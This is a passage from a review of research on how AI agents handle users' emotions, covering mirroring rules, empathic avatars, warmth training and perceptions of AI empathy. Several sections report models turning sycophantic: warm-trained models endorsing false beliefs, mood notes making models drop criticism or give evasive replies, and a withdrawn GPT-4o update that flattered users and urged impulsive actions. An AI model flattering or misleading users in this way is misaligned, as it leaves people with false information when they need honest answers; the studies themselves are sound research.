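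| Change from Uncapped to Hybrid | Calculated styles | GPT-4.1 nano | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | +0.336 | +0.131 | +0.163 |
| Synchrony | −0.171 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| Coherence | +0.027 | −0.038 (not significant) | −0.001 (not significant) |

The gain in stability was less than half as large as in the calculation, and coherence didn't improve with either model.

A supplementary analysis found surprisingly little synchrony when the instructions told the models to copy the user completely. The average was about 0.00 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.04 for Claude, so on this measure the replies resembled the user's style no more than chance would predict. Another measure, using a neural network trained to compare writing styles, gave about 0.70 for full copying in both the simulation and the original experiment. Without a figure for the steady version, it's hard to tell whether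 0.70 is high.

This strengthens the simpler explanation of the Adaptation Paradox. Brandt writes that the adaptive Kagami used the Uncapped rule, and it ran on GPT-4.1 nano. If that model couldn't turn the instructions into a matching style, participants were right to say Kagami wasn't adapting to them. Its tone would have changed without the intended resemblance to their own style.

Nobody has yet asked users to rate these rules. Brandt recommends the moving average or Hybrid for companions, and Cap or Hybrid+Radius for customer service, but these are guesses about what people would like. The simulation also replays messages that users wrote to a different chatbot, so it can't show how they would have responded to a steadier one.

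### A limit around the traveller's agent

The table below compares the rules on a single number, valence. It uses made-up valences for the traveller and is not a result from Brandt's work. The agent's persona baseline is 0.3, and both versions use α = 0.5 and a cap of 0.25. The second version must also stay within 0.2 of the baseline, which keeps its valence between 0.1 and 0.5.

| Message | Traveller's valence | Hybrid | Hybrid with a limit of 0.2 |
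|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly greeting | +0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Anger over the wrong train time | −0.8 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Apology and news of the hospital | −0.6 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Practical question | 0.0 | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| News that the father is well | +0.8 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

For the angry message, half of the gap is −0.525, so the cap allows a change of only −0.25, from 0.25 to 0.00. In the second version, the limit then raises the result to 0.10.

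The Hybrid agent doesn't immediately match the traveller's anger, and it is still subdued during the practical question. But it reacts to the good news with a valence of 0.13, which is lower than when it said hello. Starting from its baseline, the agent would have reached −0.45 after three angry messages at −0.8 and −0.76 after six. By then, it would be about as negative as the agent that copies everything.

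The limit prevents this drift however long the anger lasts, and it still lets the agent sound glad at the end. But the agent now has the same mildly pleasant valence of 0.10 for an angry complaint, a father in hospital and a question about trains, which isn't quite right for the hospital news. A wider limit would allow more concern but also more copied anger, because the rule applies the same limit to both.

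As with Subaharan's rules, starting from the agent's own appraisal instead of the user's emotion would help. The limit would then control only how strongly the agent's regret or concern affects its tone. The agent could still say clearly, in its usual manner, that it was sorry about the father.

### Attentive words and copied gestures

Kagami's users saw only text, but a visible agent can also copy a person's facial expressions and posture. In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) separated such mimicry from attentive listening. Twenty people wearing virtual-reality headsets had four short conversations with a computer-generated counsellor, who asked moderately personal questions.

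In two of the conversations, the counsellor's language model had instructions to acknowledge the participant's feelings, refer to details they had mentioned and avoid judging them. In the other two, it was professional and neutral. In only one conversation of each pair, the counsellor copied the participant's smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching, usually after two to four seconds.

| Average rating of the counsellor's empathy | No physical mimicry | Physical mimicry |
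|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 42.00 | 46.75 |
| Attentive wording | 50.90 | 51.70 |

Attentive wording raised perceived empathy by about 6.9 points on average (*p* = 0.013). Mimicry raised it by about 2.8 points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.273). Mimicry may have made the counsellor seem slightly more human (*p* = 0.052), but some participants found its movements mechanical or eerie.

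With only 20 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of mimicry. The counsellor could also copy only what people did, and some hardly smiled, tilted their heads or slouched. The evidence for attentive wording has a weakness too, because Gomez and colleagues didn't match the length of the replies, and longer replies might seem more caring whatever their content.

The participants' comments support the idea that attention matters, though. One felt "seen" because the counsellor had used their own words, and another liked that it rephrased what they had shared before asking the next question. The counsellor was copying what people said without imitating how they said it. A railway assistant could likewise mention the traveller's father and the hospital without sounding frightened.

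Several participants complained that the counsellor began talking while they were pausing to think. This made it seem unresponsive despite good wording, even when it was instructed to be attentive.

### Avatars that copied the wrong emotion

Mirroring also depends on recognising the user's emotion correctly, and mistakes are easy to notice when an avatar acts them out. Ye, Phang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Empathy*, built a phone app for a form of self-help therapy in which people comfort an avatar of themselves as a child. A classifier gives each message one of seven labels, such as happy, sad, fearful or neutral, and the child avatar acts out that emotion. A second avatar, the therapist, is designed to respond more calmly to negative emotions, although one of the paper's captions describes both avatars turning sad with the user.

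Sixteen people without a clinical diagnosis used the app for eight days. Some found the child avatar engaging when its emotion was right. One said it had correctly changed its mood after they described their own, which made them want to keep talking. Others saw it react to neutral messages or strike an intense, fearful pose that one called "weird and unexpected". Ye and colleagues point out that someone who is only mildly worried might be disturbed to see their childhood self panic.

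These mistakes occurred even though the classifier had scored about 95% in earlier tests. Part of the problem was that each label triggered a ready-made animation regardless of the emotion's intensity, so slight worry and terror could produce the same pose. This differs from strict mirroring, where the agent's intensity follows the user's.

The study had no version without mirroring, and its evidence about mirroring consists of ratings and comments, so it can't show that accurate mirroring improved anyone's experience overall, only that some people enjoyed it and that errors were jarring. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their emotional connection with the child avatar at 53.1 on average and the chatbot's empathy at 59.4.

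Giving the two avatars different roles still makes sense, because the child avatar represents the user and can show the user's emotion, while the therapist can stay calm enough to help. To address the mistakes, Ye and colleagues suggest gentler expressions and a button users could press when an emotion doesn't match how they feel.

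## Warmth, sad users and loss of accuracy

A calm, caring agent avoids mirroring its users, but it can still agree with them too readily. Replika's supportive replies often went along with dangerous plans, and steering Claude towards "loving" made it more sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether ordinary training for warmth has a similar effect. After this training, all five language models tested gave more wrong answers, especially when users were sad or had stated a false belief.

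### Making five models warmer

The researchers call a model warm if its replies lead people to infer good intentions. They started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply with more empathy, validation and informal language while keeping the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

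They then fine-tuned five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o) by training them further on the warm replies. They measured warmth with a program that calculated whether a reply was more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer. Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes.

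The table shows how much the error rate rose, on average, on four sets of questions with checkable answers.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 500 | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, so these increases are substantial. The abstract reports rises of 10 to 30 points, which must come from particular models and conditions, because the average rise is below 10 points on every test.

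### Sad users and false beliefs

The researchers also added a personal statement to each question. It expressed an emotion (happiness, sadness or anger), described the user's relationship with the model, or indicated how much was at stake. In half of the conditions the user also suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each case.

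| Addition to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| What was at stake | 7.42 |
| Relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Any of the three emotions | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| False belief | 11 |
| False belief and any of the three emotions | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap for plain questions was 6.8 points. The article gives no average for sadness combined with a false belief, so 12.1 is the closest available figure.

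Anger and happiness didn't change the gap significantly, so sadness accounts for most of the emotional effect. When the user has already stated a false belief, an emotion seems to widen the gap by only about one more point. If the traveller whose father is in hospital mistakenly says they think the next train is direct, a warm agent is more likely to confirm the mistake.

In the researchers' illustration, a user feels down about everything and believes that the Earth is flat. The warm model says it is sorry to hear that and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" The sympathy is reasonable, but agreeing with the false belief is not.

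### The models trained to be cold

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the examples contain. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates after this cold training ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower than before. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of comparisons.

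The warm models also kept most of their general abilities. Their scores on broad knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The researchers also put the warmth instructions in the system prompt of three original models instead of training them. The effects were smaller and less consistent, though accuracy fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B when users stated a false belief.

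### When the model knows how the user has been feeling

Models can also become less frank without warmth training when they are given information about a user's recent mood. Li, Menon and colleagues tested this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) with seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 200 Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 posts that express unpopular opinions.

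Each model first evaluated each post as a stranger's writing, then received the same text as a message from its own user. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone they disliked at college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. One model called this "highly unethical" when judging it as a stranger's behaviour. Replying to the juror as its user, with the information that they had been sad lately, the same model said it was natural to have feelings about the outcome.

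Even with no information about mood, the models dropped between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of their critical judgements when they spoke to the person concerned. The instructions may explain part of this gap, because only the first version explicitly asked for an evaluation. The comparison between moods doesn't have this problem, since the user's message stayed the same.

The researchers supplied the mood through a sentence in the system prompt, such as "The user has been feeling sad lately", which imitates a product's memory feature, or through an earlier exchange in which the user mentioned the mood and the model replied. The seven moods were sadness, anger, loneliness, distress, joy, contentment and optimism.

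With the system prompt, every mood made the models more likely to drop their criticism of what a user had done. Loneliness had the largest average effect, at 12.9 percentage points, followed by distress at 10.3. Joy had the smallest, at 7.8. Since even joy had an effect, some of the increase may come from having any personal note in the prompt. Testing a neutral note, such as a mention that the user has been busy lately, would have shown how much.

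In the posts with opinions, positive moods tended to turn partial agreement into full agreement. Negative moods generally made full agreement less common, but they made the models much more likely to take no position. Instead, the models restated the opinion, asked a question, discussed an uncontroversial detail or turned to the user's feelings. Li and colleagues call this "evasive sycophancy". The largest effect was for GPT-4o with angry users, where the share of disagreements that became non-committal rose by 63.2 points. That is only about 24 posts, because GPT-4o had originally disagreed with about 38 of the 400.

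Claude barely reacted to a mood in the system prompt. But when users mentioned their distress in the conversation, it dropped its criticism 16 percentage points more often than when no mood was given. A developer who tested only the memory feature would have missed this effect.

The evasive replies were more sympathetic, and their emotions were further from those in the user's post. This suggests sycophancy without mirroring, but it doesn't rule out mirroring, because the researchers compared the replies with the post, not with the mood they had supplied for the user. A reply that had become sadder to match that mood would also have counted as further from the post.

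### Why a stored mood is risky

An agent with a memory may add a note about a user's mood to the prompt long after the mood has passed. Suppose the railway assistant has stored that the traveller is distressed. A week later the father is well, and the traveller asks whether four minutes is enough to change trains. The note has nothing to do with the timetable, but it could make the agent less likely to say that the plan is bad.

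Developers could make such notes expire, just as the characters' emotions faded in the simulated town of Sentipolis. They could also have the model judge the plan first, without the note, and use the note only to choose the wording. Li and colleagues suggest a similar approach for training, separating empathetic tone from judgement, but they haven't tested it.

Holding back criticism isn't always wrong. A lonely person who describes an argument with a friend may need to feel heard first. A single-reply test can't show whether the model would have been more candid later. The case for frankness is stronger when the user is about to act.

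### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that users' stored memories sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

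Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. User ratings can't be the only measure of whether an agent responds well to emotion, because people may enjoy replies that mislead them.

### Is warmth really the cause?

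Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data causes most of the loss of accuracy. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The table shows the changes in accuracy on the tests that both studies used, averaged over the three models.

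| Test | Change with original replies (points) | Change with warm replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

On these averages, warmth did no additional harm. Training on old chat logs made the models worse at factual questions whatever the tone, probably because long conversations have little in common with short exam questions.

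This seems to conflict with the results for the cold models, which learned from the same kind of conversation and stayed accurate. Size may explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions only of their larger models, and used about a tenth as many conversations. Small models are probably easier to damage, and Llama-8B was the only one of the original five to lose general knowledge. So the data could explain much of the loss in small models, but it is a poor explanation for the loss in larger ones.

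Experiments with prompts also suggest that the training data isn't the only cause, because an instruction can lower accuracy without retraining the model. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided this loss. The effects varied a lot, though. The same always-warm instruction lowered Llama-8B's score in medical reasoning from 43.4% to 21.7% but raised its score in mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the longer prompt led it to work step by step.

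The team's experiments show little about whether warmth causes sycophancy. Before any training, the three models resisted agreeing with the user only 4–6% of the time on the team's test, so they could hardly get worse.

In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One version was always warm, while the other was direct about mathematics, firm with users who were wrong, professional about medicine and warm when people needed emotional support. The always-warm models stayed within 3 points of the originals on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, and scored highest for empathy on nearly all of the team's measures. This is fairly good evidence that a model can become warmer without losing its knowledge. But training on similar questions might have hidden a loss of accuracy, and the team didn't train a neutral version for comparison.

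On a test of honesty, however, the always-warm models scored 9 to 23 points lower than the originals, and also lower than the versions that varied their tone. The test checks whether a model's answers under pressure contradict the beliefs it states otherwise. This is weak evidence, because the test has only 125 questions and, in the first experiment, the warm models did better on it than those trained on the original replies. The result still fits the idea that a warm model may not give the right answer even when it can.

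A user's emotion can also make a model less accurate without making it agree with the user. When Shi and colleagues surrounded medical questions with emotional statements, the original Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. It sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering.

Warm models more likely lose accuracy because they learn to treat agreement as part of being kind; warm wording alone doesn't have to make them inaccurate. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so the text that models learn from contains many examples of warmth without honesty. Human raters may then reward the same habit, as ChatGPT's users apparently did.

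### Acknowledging a feeling without agreeing

If this explanation is right, a model should be able to stay kind without agreeing. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested this by scoring kindness and agreement separately. In one of its examples, a team leader is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and wants to complain that it was deliberate. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and explains that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. A sycophantic reply accepts the accusation, and a cold one corrects it without mentioning the frustration.

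A language model played the user in 500 scenarios, each with five messages that put pressure on the assistant, and another model judged the conversations. The researchers tried three system prompts: an ordinary one, one that put accuracy first, and one that asked the assistant to be accurate and also acknowledge what the user had shared. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Model | System prompt | Sycophantic | Failed to respond properly to feelings |
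|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| | Both | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| | Both | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Asking for accuracy alone made the models far less sycophantic but often cold. Asking for both accuracy and warmth removed more than half of the sycophancy in these two models and left them at least as responsive to feelings as before. The accuracy-only prompt still produced the least sycophancy, so some conflict remains, but most of it seems avoidable.

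The exact rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one that had already made another model fail. They also adjusted the combined prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere. Even so, current models evidently can be honest and kind in the same conversation if asked to be.

In 94% of the cited failures, the sycophancy came after the first reply. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the most common failure was giving in when a user insisted without offering new evidence. An agent could answer the traveller's first question correctly, then give in when the traveller, upset and in a hurry, repeats that the train must be direct.

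### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an earlier version set a default style that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and explained how to adapt it. The Spec also discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which shows that a written rule isn't enough if the training rewards something else.

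In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company did this because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance.

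None of the five values is a rule about how much emotion a model should show or whether it should match the user's. Care means attending to people's circumstances, following social and professional norms and doing reliable work, so the railway assistant should notice that the traveller is worried, but it also has to give correct train information. A new part of the Spec explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. A note that someone is lonely could reasonably affect how a model speaks to them, but it has no bearing on whether their plan is sensible.

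In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. A user who is sad, insistent and wrong is a difficult case.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that if Claude has something like emotions, it wants Claude to be able to express them in suitable contexts. The company especially wants to avoid Claude habitually hiding negative states or pretending to be calmer than it is. But it also expects Claude to adjust how much it shows, as a good professional would, and often to be patient and composed.

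The constitution lets Claude adapt its tone to the setting while its values and personality stay the same. Claude can therefore match a user's style to some extent, but its character shouldn't change with the user's mood. It may also present bad news compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone. Anthropic sets this limit because people need to be able to trust what AI systems say as these systems become more capable and influential. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid being deliberately vague, which would rule out many of the evasive replies that lonely and distressed users received in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

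## What makes people feel understood by an AI

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to show care, but whether users feel cared for depends partly on who they think wrote the reply. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, recent surveys suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

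Psychologists have mostly studied perceived empathy, or how much understanding and care people see in a reply. In their experiments, people usually rate replies by language models as more empathic than replies by other people. They also rate a reply as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it.

### Higher ratings for AI, more choices for humans

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI. In the first of four studies, participants read 20 short descriptions of suffering, such as going to tell your father how much you care about him and finding that he has died in his sleep. They imagined themselves in each situation, wrote three words for how they felt, and picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI".

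The labels accurately identified whether a human or an AI wrote each reply. Five student research assistants wrote the human replies, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the others. After reading each reply, participants rated how empathic it was and how comforted, cared for and validated it made them feel.

The second study repeated this with students. The third added happy situations and used human replies that an earlier team had selected for quality, some written by trained crisis-line volunteers. In the fourth, people described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. Later they received replies to at most two, one from each source they had chosen.

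| Study | Participants | Situations | Chose the human | AI's lead in empathy | AI's lead in feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152, online | 20 imagined | 57.1% | 0.89 (one combined rating) | |
| 2 | 196 students | 20 imagined | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | 16 imagined, half of them happy | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148, online | 6 of their own | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

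The leads are in points on a seven-point scale, and all are statistically significant. Wenger and colleagues call this pattern the AI empathy choice paradox.

People could prefer a human source and still rate the AI's replies highly, because they chose a source before reading the reply and rated the reply afterwards. They may have expected more from a human and then been pleasantly surprised by the AI. The averages don't show whether people chose the AI more often as they read more of its replies, which would help to test this explanation.

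Participants also rated only replies from the source they had picked, which weakens the ratings. In the fourth study, this meant the human and AI replies answered different situations. People may have saved their more painful experiences for a human, which would have made it harder for the human to reply well.

The preference for humans is consistent but modest. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that some people do want empathy from AI. There is no sign of such a group among the students in the second study. If every student had picked the human deck with the same probability, 57.8%, about 68% of them would have mostly picked the human and 18% would have mostly picked the AI. The actual shares were 69% and 16%. In the two online samples, about a quarter of people mostly picked the AI, somewhat more than chance would produce.

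### Does effort explain it?

One proposed explanation is that people value human empathy because it takes effort, which signals that the recipient matters. Wenger and colleagues found some support for this. In the second study, each additional point of perceived effort was associated with an empathy score 1.00 points higher for human replies, but only 0.59 points higher for AI replies.

But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, by 0.23 to 0.78 points on a five-point scale. Perceived effort could therefore help explain why the AI's replies scored well, but it is a poor explanation for why people avoided them. Participants may also have answered the question as if the AI were a person, since it's unclear what effort by a language model would mean.

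A general reluctance to use AI could also explain the result, since people are wary of advice from algorithms on many subjects, not just of their empathy. Unfamiliarity with AI seems a less likely explanation, because Cameron reports that frequent users weren't more willing to choose its empathy.

The humans in these studies were strangers. Cameron suggests that people might accept a clumsier reply from someone who knows them, such as a friend. The experiments also didn't include AI companions that people had built up a history with over months of conversation.

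### The same words with a different label

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak separated the effect of a reply's words from the effect of its stated source. They asked participants to describe a complex situation in their lives, randomly gave them a reply from a human or an AI, and varied which of the two it was labelled as coming from. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but labelling a reply as AI-written made them feel less heard. When the labels were correct, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by both.

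In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked 556 people to judge AI and human replies to other people's experiences. GPT-4 wrote the AI replies. The human replies came from either five online participants selected for their compassionate writing or five crisis-line volunteers. Judges saw both replies to each experience, rated their compassion from 1 to 5 and picked the better one.

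| AI compared with | AI's lead without labels | AI's lead with labels | Picked the AI without labels | Picked the AI with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected online writers | 0.65 | 0.27 | 68% | 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 | 74% | 62% |

Labels cut the AI's lead by more than half but didn't remove it. The volunteers normally help people by telephone, which may partly explain their low scores. There were also only five of them, and they did no better than the selected online writers.

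Even with labels, most of these judges' choices favoured the AI, whereas most choices in the studies by Wenger and colleagues favoured humans. This could be because these judges had already read both replies, or because they didn't need comfort themselves.

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI by keeping the words the same. In nine studies with 6,282 people, an AI wrote the replies to participants' own emotional experiences. Participants found a reply more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written it. This benefit shrank if they suspected that the human had used AI.

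In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated one of these studies with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants described an experience and waited 60 seconds while a human or an AI supposedly wrote a reply. Among the 272 people in the analysis, replies attributed to a human scored 9.15 out of 10 for empathy, and those attributed to an AI scored 8.46. The gap was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original study of 725 people. Both groups found the replies very empathic, and the gap doesn't seem to depend on one model.

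*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites an analysis of 19 results in which AI-written text had an advantage of 0.54 standard deviations, similar in size to the disadvantage of the AI label. Which effect is larger in a given experiment may depend mostly on how good the human writers are. In the studies by Wenger and colleagues, the AI's lead fell from more than 0.8 points to about 0.2 when its replies were compared with selected human replies.

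Involving a human may not avoid the penalty either. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled as coming from a human and an AI together as no more empathic than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone.

### Understanding, sharing and caring

Rubin and colleagues divide empathy into three parts: understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to help. An agent that mirrors a user appears to do the second.

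According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people found AI replies that emphasised sharing or caring less empathic if they thought an AI had written them. This belief made almost no difference for replies that focused on understanding. Zhao found a similar pattern, with a smaller, non-significant gap for understanding. People seem willing to believe that an AI understands them, but they doubt that it feels sad with them or worries about them.

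In the first two studies by Wenger and colleagues, some replies were meant to share in the person's experience and others to express warm concern. The AI's lead over humans was greater for concern, though this result was exploratory, and sharing a feeling isn't quite the same as mirroring its intensity. Still, both sets of findings suggest that telling users "I'm heartbroken too" is one of the less promising ways for an AI to make them feel understood. Showing that it has grasped their situation depends less on whether they believe it has feelings.

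Caring language may still be worthwhile. When Ovsyannikova and colleagues correctly labelled each reply as written by an AI or a human, the AI had its largest lead on caring, scoring 3.24 to the humans' 2.69. Their questions were about what the text did, such as offering comfort or support, so readers could agree that a reply offered comfort without believing that its writer cared.

AI makes people feel understood partly by following a formula. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues identified ten tactics in empathic writing, including validating someone's feelings and paraphrasing what they said, and found that language models consistently combine such tactics in a template that people like. In the article by the Association for Psychological Science, Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, argues that a model trained on the writing of millions of people produces something like the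 average of their attempts at comfort, without the awkwardness of any one person.

That may help in a single reply but become a drawback by the fiftieth. A user who hears the same validation every evening will probably notice the pattern, and an average of many writers is a weak basis for a distinctive persona. Experiments with one reply per situation can't detect either problem.

They also reveal little about whether an agent should have an emotional state. ChatGPT wrote empathic replies without any stored mood, so a persistent state isn't necessary for a good single reply, but it might still help over a longer conversation. The user study of the chain-of-emotion agent involved whole conversations, but they were short and the benefits were uncertain.

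### Two weeks with a companion

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) followed 19 people who used a companion called PAIR for 14 days. They completed 1,093 sessions, about four per person per day. In each session, a user described something that had happened, and PAIR estimated their valence, arousal and dominance. It then chose a way to help based on how intense the emotion was, whether the user could control the situation and when the event took place. PAIR also stored recurring worries, earlier advice and the user's corrections.

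To choose PAIR's instructions, the researchers compared four ways of prompting Claude Opus 4.8 to infer emotions from 30 real events. The two versions that included appraisal ranked above a plain request and a version based on neuroscience. Three of the researchers supplied the events and judged the answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The test was small, and the judges were unlikely to be typical users.

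PAIR's estimates in the two-week study were closer to people's own ratings for valence and dominance than for arousal. The size of the error had little connection with how well people felt PAIR understood them. In interviews, they said they felt understood when PAIR explored the circumstances and acknowledged their emotion.

The weak correlation counts against the idea that an agent needs to copy a user's emotion precisely. If people hardly notice small errors in an estimate, matching the intensity more exactly should bring little benefit. But the correlation could also be weak because most of PAIR's estimates were good enough, and a large error, such as mistaking grief for joy, would surely still matter.

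Users felt more positive after the guided conversations, and anxious users became calmer. Over the two weeks, people rated the conversations as increasingly helpful, even though their messages became shorter. They valued PAIR remembering their experiences and were less satisfied when it forgot a correction or repeated advice. That dissatisfaction is consistent with a good template becoming less effective with repeated use.

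The improvement could have come from PAIR's memory, but people may also have learned how to get useful answers from PAIR. Ratings of Auri, the companion with a simulated daily life, rose in the second week even among students whose version hadn't changed. The emotional information PAIR stored was about the user, so the PAIR study supports remembering what happened to someone but doesn't test whether the agent should have a lasting mood of its own.

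Quan and colleagues also describe an analysis of 32 randomised trials of AI support, which found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of the trials didn't follow people beyond eight weeks. Two weeks is short compared with the time some people spend with an AI companion.

### Does it help if an agent seems to have a mind?

An emotional state might help less directly, by making the agent seem able to feel. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) tested whether an AI seems a better companion when people believe it has a mind. Participants, recruited at places such as fairs, shops and a museum, received one of two descriptions of a Replika companion called Jackie. One said that Jackie thinks and has "deep mind and emotion". The other said that Jackie computes answers from a database, with no mind or emotion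 behind them. Everyone then talked to the same Jackie for 15 minutes.

Participants rated two sides of companionship on a scale from 1 to 7. Connection, which included feeling in sync and present together, averaged 2.55. Personal benefit, such as feeling inspired or fulfilled, averaged 3.29. The description of a mind raised ratings of connection somewhat, but not ratings of personal benefit.

The beliefs people held before the conversation also mattered. Those who thought AI could feel were more likely to see Jackie as someone to connect with. Those who thought AI could plan, remember and judge were more likely to expect personal benefit, but only if they already had a strong sense of meaning in life.

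Banks and Li changed what people read about Jackie, not how Jackie behaved, so their study doesn't show that an agent with visible moods would be a better companion. The description that gave Jackie a mind also called Jackie "a warm personality", so its effect may have come from leading people to expect warmth. Talking with Jackie didn't persuade many people that Jackie could feel. They rated AI's capacity for feelings at 2.31 before the conversation and Jackie's at 2.29 afterwards.

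Developers also should not improve these ratings by telling users that an agent has deep emotions, because users who believe it may feel obliged to look after the agent's mood.

### Scoring emotional fit without rewarding mirroring

Even a long study could lead to the wrong conclusion if its measure favoured agents that copy the user. One of the three questions behind Ovsyannikova and colleagues' compassion score was whether a reply reflected the emotional state in the prompt. A reply that only repeated the writer's despair could score well on that question.

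Lv, Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026). Their benchmark, FACET, tests models on ten abilities in English and Chinese. One is "emotion matching", which they define as a tone coordinated with the user's valence but also sensitive to the situation, and which they distinguish from "simple mirroring".

In one example, a user has spent a long time planning a date at an amusement park, and their boyfriend cancels to see his friends. In the bad reply, the agent tells the user to stay positive and find a new hobby. In the good reply, it compares the news to "a balloon deflating all at once" and acknowledges the effort that went into the plan. The tone is subdued, but the agent describes the user's disappointment without claiming to be disappointed too.

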